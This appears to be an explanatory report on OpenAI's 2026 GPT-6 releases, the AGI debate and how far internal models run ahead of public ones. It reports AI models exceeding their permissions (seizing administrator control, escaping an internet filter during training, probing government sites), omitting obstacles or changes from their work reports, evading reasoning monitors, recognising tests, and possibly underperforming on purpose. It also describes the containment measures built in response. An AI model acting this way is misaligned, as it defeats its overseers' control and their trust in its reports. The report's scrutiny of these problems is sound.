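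OpenAI judged this good enough for release, and the better behaviour supports that decision. But the monitors are there for cases where training has failed, so good average behaviour cannot fully make up for weaker monitoring. OpenAI's own monitoring had also failed recently. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*, an experimental version of Astra had gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, and staff did not immediately notice. Altman told reporters that Astra had gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had not asked for changes to its safeguards.

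### Sol, Luna and free users

OpenAI introduced Sol and Luna on 22 September. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*, it upgraded Sol to GPT-6.1 at DevDay, its developer conference, a few weeks after Astra's launch. OpenAI brought GPT-6 to all ChatGPT users on 7 and 8 October, nearly five weeks after the first organisations got Astra.

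Only paying customers could use Astra, the GPT-6 model that OpenAI had graded Critical, and most of them could not use its full hacking ability. Astra was mainly in Work and Codex, so most paying users who only chatted with ChatGPT had Sol. Free users had Luna. People who heard in October that everyone now had GPT-6 might have wrongly thought that they had Astra.

The table covers the GPT-6 family up to November 2026. API prices are per million tokens sent to the model and per million tokens it produces.

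| Model | Who could use it, and when | Price or condition | What OpenAI withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations from 3 September; Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers and API customers within about a week | Within subscription allowances; API $10 and $50 | Writing exploits and other advanced cyber work |
| GPT-6 Astra with fewer cyber refusals | A small group of testers, then approved members of Daybreak Blue | OpenAI's approval | Use outside the approved security work |
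| GPT-6 Sol, later GPT-6.1 Sol | From 22 September; most paid chat | Within paid plans; API $2 and $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol | Astra, for people on the cheapest paid plan |
| GPT-6 Luna | Introduced 22 September; free users from 7 and 8 October | Free | The larger models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not released | None | The whole model |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected security customers, November | OpenAI's approval | Any public access |
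| GPT-6.2 Astra | Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers and API customers, 17 November | Within subscription allowances; API $8 and $40 | More cyber help than with GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | The same customers, 17 November | Within subscription allowances; API $2 and $10 | Higher-risk cyber help |

GPT-6 Cyber had the tightest controls. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reported that OpenAI restricted the model's high-risk tools to approved internet addresses and continuously monitored the model for unauthorised behaviour. An attacker with only a stolen password therefore could not use those tools from their own computer.

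### GPT-6.1 Astra and the September pause

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company was shelving it after internal safety tests. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

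A coding agent asked to repair one program might show both faults. It could change another program's settings without permission, then report that the repair was finished without mentioning the change or a test it had skipped. The user might not find out until something else broke. Faults like these matter more as people give agents longer tasks and check less of their work.

OpenAI's explanation did not name a test or give a score, so it is unclear how badly GPT-6.1 Astra failed. It is also unclear whether the update behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra or whether OpenAI had raised its standards. Less than a month earlier, the company had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model. If the update was worse, newer versions of a model do not reliably become safer. If OpenAI had raised its standards, GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, might not have passed them either.

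OpenAI was also having trouble containing its models during training. According to the Press Trust of India, on 20 September an agent in a training run got past the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had also announced that it was pausing all other work that involved training or evaluating its most capable models, or running them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Both accounts may be right, since the earlier incidents would have made an escape in September more alarming.

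OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards. Bloomberg reported on 17 November that the company had only recently resumed, after cutting off the models' internet access. The pause therefore lasted less than eight weeks.

A day later, OpenAI said it now trains frontier models without live internet access, in sandboxes on virtual machines, which separate a program from the computer it runs on. Further barriers cut the whole group of computers off from the internet. OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to get online, escape, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

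The company also began to require safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before OpenAI releases it to customers. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

The September pause did not stop OpenAI from releasing models it had already trained. GPT-6 reached all ChatGPT users less than two weeks after OpenAI announced the pause, probably before training had resumed. OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol while holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Ordinary ChatGPT users might therefore not have noticed the pause, although it could have delayed later models.

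### GPT-6.2 Astra and the self-improvement rating

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. This time subscribers got the new models on launch day. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that API rates for Astra had fallen by 20%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also announced a 60% cut in the price of cached input, which is text that the system has already received and can reuse. A job that sends 200,000 new tokens and gets 20,000 back cost $3 with GPT-6 Astra, but costs $2.40 with GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol.

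OpenAI's cheaper model had nearly caught up with its old flagship. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol scored the same as GPT-6 Astra on one independent index of general ability. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated the risk from both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, as Critical for cyber abilities and High for biology and chemistry. In early September only OpenAI's flagship had a Critical rating. By mid-November its everyday model had one too, and that model's API price was a fifth of the original Astra's.

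OpenAI responded by making the public versions refuse more requests. It acknowledged that this would block some legitimate research and that both models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber work. At launch, it planned to reduce cyber refusals only for a smaller group separately approved for Daybreak Red. A paying customer who upgraded in November therefore got a more capable model that helped less with security.

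News reports also described GPT-6.2 Astra as having a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to contribute to building better AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the tests behind this rating. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes the card's conclusion that Astra meets the High threshold and GPT-6.2 Sol does not. The card describes Astra as the first model at this level that OpenAI has deployed externally, which doesn't rule out that an unreleased model reached the level earlier.

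Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would, compared with how they worked in 2024. This is well below the Critical level, which a superhuman research scientist would meet.

The tests resembled parts of an AI researcher's job. In one, the model received the code and records of failed OpenAI experiments and had to find out why they failed. In another, it had to write a small program that ran a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip. In others, it had to shorten the training of a small language model or improve an existing model within a fixed budget. thezvi doubted that these tests gave a complete picture but thought they were adequate when combined with what staff had learned from using the model.

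The High rating did not require OpenAI to sell only to vetted customers. Besides its general rule about minimising risks before release, the April 2025 framework requires strong security controls at this level to help prevent theft of the weights. The measures Infobae reported were also mostly internal. Before letting more of its staff use the model in Codex, OpenAI evaluated the model's behaviour and improved the isolation of its research environments. It also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

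OpenAI focused on internal controls because it feared that a model helping with research could change the code that scores an experiment, produce bad training data, or mislead researchers about what happened. The model's contribution might look like ordinary work and cause no harm at first, but later models and their safety tests could depend on it. Removing the model from ChatGPT would not prevent this. However, a model that can help OpenAI's researchers can also help researchers elsewhere, and public release makes that help available to anyone who pays.

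thezvi gave OpenAI credit for admitting the rating but did not expect its precautions to be enough if they were ever badly needed. He pointed out that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and was better at evading the reasoning monitors in some tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real work, so similar scores could hide a decline. He also suspected that it had sensed it was being tested on biology and underperformed, whether or not it did so deliberately. That would explain why some results barely improved, but he inferred it from a mixed set of scores, and other explanations are possible.

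The card also described a problem similar to one of OpenAI's two stated reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which was poor reporting to users. When reporting on their work, both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they had met. OpenAI released them anyway and said it was investigating the cause. They may still have done better on this than GPT-6.1 Astra, whose scores are not in Bloomberg's account, but OpenAI's release standard evidently allowed some of this behaviour.

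### What decided each release

OpenAI sold models with dangerous abilities to the public but restricted what customers could do with them. GPT-6 Astra had a Critical grade for cyber abilities, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the same grade and a High rating for self-improvement. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved.

This difference has a practical reason. A company can train a model to refuse requests for exploits, use classifiers to catch those that get through, and still sell the model for everything else. It has no comparable filter for a model that exceeds its instructions, because the model can do this in any task. If an AGI's main problem were that people could use it to write exploits, the public could probably use a restricted version, but if the AGI exceeded its instructions, the company would have a stronger reason to withhold it entirely.

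OpenAI has shelved only one model in this family, however, and doing so was relatively easy because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, GPT-6.1 Sol could serve many of the same customers, and a replacement followed within two months. The decision still weakened OpenAI's position, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some measures before OpenAI replaced it. A company that had built the first AGI and had nothing similar on sale would lose much more by waiting. It might also have more reason to fear releasing the model, so the GPT-6.1 decision is weak evidence about what it would choose.

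Anthropic took a different approach when it faced a similar problem with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It kept the model from the public, who waited 63 days for a restricted model of the same class. OpenAI released Astra to subscribers within about a week of giving it to its first customers. The difference may reflect better safeguards by September, more competition, or the companies' own preferences, but one company's releases are not enough to separate these causes.

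The known cases also leave out any model that OpenAI built but never mentioned. The public heard about GPT-6.1 Astra because its planned release was close and the decision to shelve it became news. If the company decided much earlier to keep a model for its own research, outsiders might never learn that it had made a release decision.

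## Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI

Anyone who pays for ChatGPT Plus has been able to use GPT-6 Astra since September 2026, so if Astra is AGI, the public already has AGI. Otherwise, its release shows only how OpenAI sells a strong model, and the release of a real AGI could go differently. Astra meets the loosest definitions of AGI and almost certainly fails the strictest. For several definitions in between, nobody has published the comparison with human workers needed to tell whether Astra meets them.

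### Who said AGI had arrived

At the launch briefing on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified.

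He was less definite about the model in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He thought either Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

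OpenAI did not formally declare AGI at the launch. Its official posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term. The technology writer M.G. Siegler summed up Brockman's answer as "yes-ish" in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Altman, though sceptical of the term, told TIME that he expected AGI by the end of the year. He may have meant Astra, which was not on sale at the time, or a later model.

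The claim with the fewest caveats came from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, the birthplace of AGI. Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre campus there. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted that Huang didn't define AGI. Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Fortune (2026) reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

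Huang's financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but his earlier statements make his claim hard to use as evidence about Astra. In March, Fortune (2026) quoted him saying "I think we've achieved AGI", using the loose test of whether AI could build a billion-dollar business. If AGI already existed in March, Astra did not create it in September. TechSpot reports that Huang also called the milestone senseless on an earnings call.

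### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

Brockman pointed to Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games made by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. An AI model receives each frame of the game as text, chooses an action, and receives the next frame.

The score depends on how many actions the model needs, so a model that tries everything until something works will score worse than one that quickly works out the rules. As a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

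A model also needs a harness, the software that connects it to the game and controls what it can remember. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses long conversations so that less is lost.

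Memory affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to none, 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had complained about this effect before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing the conversation raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so it argued that tests without them understate what its customers get. It also estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on those games, so ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve every game evidently doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all efficiently.

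OpenAI's launch table compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol got its score with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 62.7% with that same harness. This is still a very large gain over its predecessor.

The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The higher one is closer to what the public can use, because paying ChatGPT and Codex users get the model with its memory. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. But Brockman told Stratechery that as long as a system learns and adapts, it is a detail whether it stores what it learns in its weights or in a written scratchpad. On that view, the 99.9% is a fair measure of Astra.

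Even with the higher score, ARC Prize did not conclude that Astra was AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which is good evidence of efficiency. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much real work, and they cover a small part of what people can learn. ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise its standard in response to Astra.

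An earlier result also weakens the case for treating the score as evidence of AGI. Franzen wrote that Nvidia reported 100% on all 25 public games in August, using its own harness. TNW identified the model in that harness as Claude Opus 5, which scores 30.2% without it. The public games are easier because developers can study them in advance, but anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its 99.9% score would still have to explain why Nvidia's system doesn't qualify.

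### Mathematics and professional work

Astra did about as well on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI reported a score of 97.6%, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also helped with new research on prime numbers. Mathematicians knew that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and one had recently reduced that number to 240. The new research reduced it to 186.

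These results are strong evidence of mathematical ability but weak evidence of generality, since a system that excels at mathematics might still be poor at other work, such as running a payroll. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That result calls for caution too, because a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, warned against crediting one system with the combined work of several.

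Tests of office work are closer to most definitions of AGI, and Astra's results on them are much less impressive. OpenAI reported these scores for Astra and two other models:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | Operate a computer through its screen | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Carry out professional tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
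| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Write software and run systems from a command line | 57.9% | 37.3% | 52.6% |
| AutomationBench | Complete multi-step business workflows across several programs | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% |

Astra's AutomationBench score is more than double its predecessor's, but a business would still have to check its work on such tasks. The OSWorld score includes credit for partly finished tasks, so it probably overstates how often Astra finishes a task. OpenAI's tables compare Astra only with other models, so they don't show how often it would beat a competent professional.

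The independent testing company Artificial Analysis found a smaller improvement overall. On the version of its Intelligence Index in use at the launch, Astra scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. This ranking was soon out of date, because the company released a version with harder tasks the next day. Still, if AGI arrived with Astra, it is hard to see why Sol, with the same score, was not AGI too. Brockman's remark that the previous model might have crossed the threshold allows for the possibility that it was.

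Artificial Analysis also found that Astra was better than Sol at some kinds of work and worse at others. Astra gained about 80 Elo points on long tasks involving professional knowledge. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale an 80-point lead means winning about 61% of them. But Astra lost roughly as many points on GDPval-AA, which Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* described as covering workplace tasks in 44 occupations. Astra also did worse at customer service and at reasoning over long documents.

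Small differences in the published scores deserve little weight. According to TNW, Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that the company had changed five results after publication. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, for example, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Two Stanford researchers called this "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, and an industry researcher told Fortune that scores often shift just before a launch. Such changes are too small to explain the gains on ARC-AGI-3 and AutomationBench, but Astra's narrow leads over its rivals may not be real.

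By November, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 had matched or passed Astra on some measures. Anyone who counts Astra as AGI should therefore probably count them too, which would mean the public has a choice of AGIs from competing companies.

### Astra against each definition

There is no generally accepted test for AGI, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) explained. The society assessed Astra against the tests researchers have proposed, beginning with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. For this test, it relied on results from earlier GPT models. Other tests require a body. Astra is software, so it can't attempt the coffee test, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The society concluded that Astra's results cover several proposed parts of general intelligence, but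 that nobody has directly tested it on others.

The definitions of AGI discussed earlier give different answers:

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: can do things nobody directly trained it to do | Yes | So could language models in 2023 |
| OpenAI's short version: generally smarter than humans | Undecided | Astra beats most people at mathematics and new puzzles, but the definition doesn't say which humans or which tasks count |
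| ARC Prize: acquires any human skill as efficiently as a human | Undecided | Astra learns closed games efficiently, but most other skills are untested |
| OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous, and better than humans at most economically valuable work | Probably not | Its scores on multi-step office work are too low, and it can't do physical work |
| Forecasting Research Institute: on sale, affordable, and better than top-tenth professionals in every desk occupation | Probably not | Astra is on sale, but nothing published shows it reaching that standard |
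| Metaculus, which includes robotics | No | OpenAI released Astra to operate software, not robots |
| Kokotajlo: at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task | Almost certainly not | One task at which the best human is better would be enough to rule it out |

Brockman used OpenAI's short definition of AGI, which makes his claim easiest to defend but is also the hardest to test. It is also unclear whether Astra meets the common definition, which refers to most cognitive work. To find out, researchers would have to give Astra and ordinary professionals the same broad sample of desk work, with the same tools and amount of help, and compare the results. The benchmarks published at the launch don't make this comparison.

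Safeguards can also affect whether the public version counts as AGI. The public version of Astra refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which some security specialists write for a living. If such refusals covered more than a tenth of those specialists' useful tasks, the public version could not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's 90% requirement, however good it was at everything else. A model could then meet the definition until its developer removed some abilities to make it safe to sell to the public.

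### The case for and against

The best argument for calling Astra AGI is its breadth. The same model proves theorems, works out unfamiliar games and prepares legal documents. It can also use ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard, whereas earlier AI agents needed a programmer to write a connector for each one. Brockman, an OpenAI executive, told Stratechery that some written instructions the company had carefully developed for earlier models made Astra perform worse, because it found better methods by itself. He was describing his own company's product, but one would expect this sort of result from a more general system.

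Defenders can also argue that the critics ask too much. Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the market research company Forrester. Marcus then referred to ten varied tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed, of which a system should complete at least eight. Forrester objected that several of these look more like tests of superintelligence (ability far beyond any human's) than of AGI. The objection has some force, because people have general intelligence and most of them could not solve a single Tier 4 problem.

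Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if Astra didn't fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. This was a prediction, and he didn't list any actual failures. A system that solves research problems but makes childish mistakes is hard to trust with a whole job, because its successes don't show where it will fail. Walsh also pointed out that ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of intelligence. ARC Prize says something similar.

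Rebecca Johnson, who faulted both of OpenAI's definitions, doesn't believe, on the public evidence, that Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it against. Her argument applies equally to the claim that Astra has definitely fallen short. But the burden of proof falls on those who claim AGI has arrived, and neither Brockman nor Huang gave a standard that Astra could have failed.

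### What a formal declaration would change

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its main early commercial partner, from 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, Microsoft had a reason to contest that declaration, and the definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle the disagreement.

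A later agreement used a financial test. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 contract, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but a narrow system might have passed this test by being very profitable, and a brilliant system with little commercial use would have failed it.

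The two companies changed the process in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, and its cloud service, Azure, would keep the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's API. OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue until the panel verified AGI (Microsoft, 2025). In return, Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The companies confirmed in a joint statement in February 2026 that the definition and the process had not changed.

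The terms changed again two months later. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. The companies announced only the main terms, not the full contract, so some smaller provision about AGI could remain.

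If OpenAI had released Astra at the start of 2026 and formally declared it AGI, the expert panel would have had to rule on the claim. A ruling in OpenAI's favour would have ended the payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights. By September a declaration would apparently have ended neither, so the old contract can't be the reason OpenAI avoided making one.

The change also removed one way a declaration of AGI could have limited public access. Under the 2019 arrangement, Microsoft's licence would not have covered an OpenAI model that counted as AGI, so people who used OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's products might not have had access to that model. Microsoft can now sell OpenAI's models through 2032 whether or not anyone calls them AGI.

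## How far company models run ahead of public ones

Among the 2026 models that outsiders can date, companies had new abilities at least one to three months before the public did. This internal lead was probably longer, because only the companies know when each ability first appeared. A lead of a few months matters more when AI improves quickly, and during that time the company can use the model itself, including to build the next one.

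### Why companies are ahead

Company models are unavoidably somewhat ahead of public ones because of testing and safeguards, and worrying test results widen the gap. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that that summer's pauses had already delayed Astra's release by some weeks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

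The pauses held back OpenAI's own researchers as well as its customers. OpenAI said that on 18 August a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs had yet to move to more secure systems, and that safety work would move first. A delay like this adds more to the public's wait than to the company's time using the model.

Cost also contributes to the gap, because a company can run an expensive model for a few hundred researchers long before it can afford to offer it to millions of people. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reported that an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and computer science for roughly $2,000 of computing, or about $200 each. That is very cheap for a problem that had been open for at least a decade, but far too expensive for a subscriber's everyday question.

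Companies also build models that they never mean to sell, and these stay ahead of public models until a later public release catches up. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described one, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the company's strongest model available to vetted customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted the company as saying that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of these. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary in the newsletter thezvi, offered other possible reasons: the model might be too specialised in internal tasks, too dangerous to sell, or too useful to competitors.

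A company may also want secrecy for its own sake. In his post for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo expects companies to divide their staff so that only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff know what the latest systems can do. AI would do much of the research, so the project would need fewer people than earlier secret projects in the technology industry. He acknowledges that secrecy would be hard if an AGI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers.

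### How outsiders can date an unreleased ability

Outsiders can usually establish only the latest date by which a model had an ability. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026, reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. The tests came before the card, and some partners had already used the model for several weeks, so it probably had these abilities by March.

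Research announcements provide similar dates. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) disclosed on 20 February 2026 that the company had run an internal model on ten research-level mathematics problems. This shows that by February OpenAI had a model it considered worth trying on such problems, but not that the model solved them, because experts have to check proofs in such specialised areas. At least one other company uses unreleased models this way, since Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions an unreleased research version of a rival's model.

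Anthropic's risk reports give firmer dates than most announcements because each covers a stated period. The August report covered events up to 15 July, so Model 2 existed at least a month before the public heard of it.

Outside evaluators see more than the public does. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, received a private supplement to Anthropic's February risk report. The supplement included some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research, and the questions from a staff survey about internal models. METR had also seen a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic removed before publication. METR can therefore check claims that other outsiders have to take on trust, but readers have to rely on its judgement of evidence they can't see.

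Governments may also hear about release plans early. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

Press reports based on unnamed sources can reveal models that companies have not discussed, as the Wall Street Journal's report on the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra did. These reports are better evidence that a model exists than of when it gained its abilities, because a source inside the company may know the planned launch date but not when a test score first rose.

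### Kokotajlo's estimate and the dated cases

Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months covers only the time before a model is announced, so companies' internal lead over public models could be longer. He kept the post in draft for about a year before publishing it, so the guess may apply to an earlier period. GPT-4 fits his range, because OpenAI announced it about seven months after training ended.

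The table gives minimum leads for four cases from 2026. Each period starts with the first dated evidence of the ability, so the true lead is longer.

| Model | First dated evidence | Public release of something comparable | Minimum lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, plus some weeks of earlier use by partners | 9 June, as Fable 5, without the hacking ability | 63 days, plus those weeks |
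| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Around 20 May, when OpenAI announced its geometry result | Unclear; possibly Astra in September | Two months, or three and a half if Astra was comparable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August, when OpenAI announced the ten solved problems | Within ten days of 3 September, for most paying customers | 33 days, plus up to ten more |
| The model behind the 722 mathematics manuscripts | By 9 September | Not by 6 October; possibly GPT-6.2 Astra in November | 27 days, or about ten weeks if GPT-6.2 Astra was comparable |

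Astra's hacking ability is the clearest case of a company quickly announcing what it had found. In August, OpenAI found that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and it announced this within about a day, though the model may have had the ability for some time before anyone tested it. OpenAI had a particular reason to hurry because the finding concerned a danger to other people's computers. A company might wait much longer to announce that a model had become better at designing chips.

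The long-horizon model shows that the gap also depends on what the company announces. OpenAI designed this model to work by itself for very long periods, and it produced the Erdős disproof announced in May. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the company found the disproof while still evaluating the model. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) revealed that staff had also been using the model in their work. It had behaved in ways that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI had paused access, added safeguards and restored limited use. Staff had been using it again for several weeks before this disclosure. The public therefore learned that the model was hard to control two months after learning what it could do in mathematics.

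OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes solution, which Willison (2026) discussed in early September, came from an unreleased model that also wrote 722 mathematics manuscripts. OpenAI published the manuscripts on 6 October, when the model was still not on sale. Many came with computer-checkable proofs, but the company warned that others might contain errors. The model's lead over public ones was at least ten weeks if GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, could do the same work, and longer if it could not.

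The lead can also differ from one ability to another within a single model, and it can last indefinitely if a company permanently reserves an ability for vetted users. People who bought Fable 5 in June got most of Mythos Preview's abilities two months after that model was announced. They did not get its hacking ability, and in Anthropic's own cyber tests Fable 5 performed at about the level of the older Opus 4.8.

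Kokotajlo defined the gap as ending when a model is announced, and by that definition Astra's may have been much shorter than three months. If the gap instead ends at public release, the 2026 cases reach the lower end of his range only if partners had Mythos Preview for nearly a month before April, or if Astra was the first public model to match the long-horizon model. None of the cases supports a gap of nine months. But the table would not include a model that a company had kept secret for nine months, so the cases are better evidence that leads can be short than that they usually are.

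### What a lead in months means in ability

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed at about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

If time horizons double every D months, a model that is L months ahead can do tasks 2^(L/D) times as long. With a doubling time of four months, that is about 1.7 times as long for a three-month lead (2^(3/4)) and about 4.8 times as long for a nine-month lead (2^(9/4)). The table shows how much this ratio depends on the doubling time.

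| Doubling time | Lead of 1 month | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 times as long | 1.3 times | 2.4 times |
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 2.0 times | 8.0 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 22.6 times |

METR's measurements from 2019 to 2025 gave a doubling time of about seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave about three months (89 days) for the period since 2024. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic were about four months. The last row uses two months, which nobody has measured, to show what would happen if progress sped up.

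A company's lead over public models can stay the same in months but grow in hours of work. Suppose the best public model has a time horizon of 20 hours, meaning it can complete half of the projects that take a person that long, and the company's internal model is three months ahead. If time horizons double every four months, the internal model's is about 34 hours, less than two working days longer. A year later, both horizons have doubled three times, to 160 hours (about a month of work) for the public model and about 269 hours (almost seven weeks) for the internal one. The lead is still three months, but the difference is now 109 hours, or nearly three working weeks.

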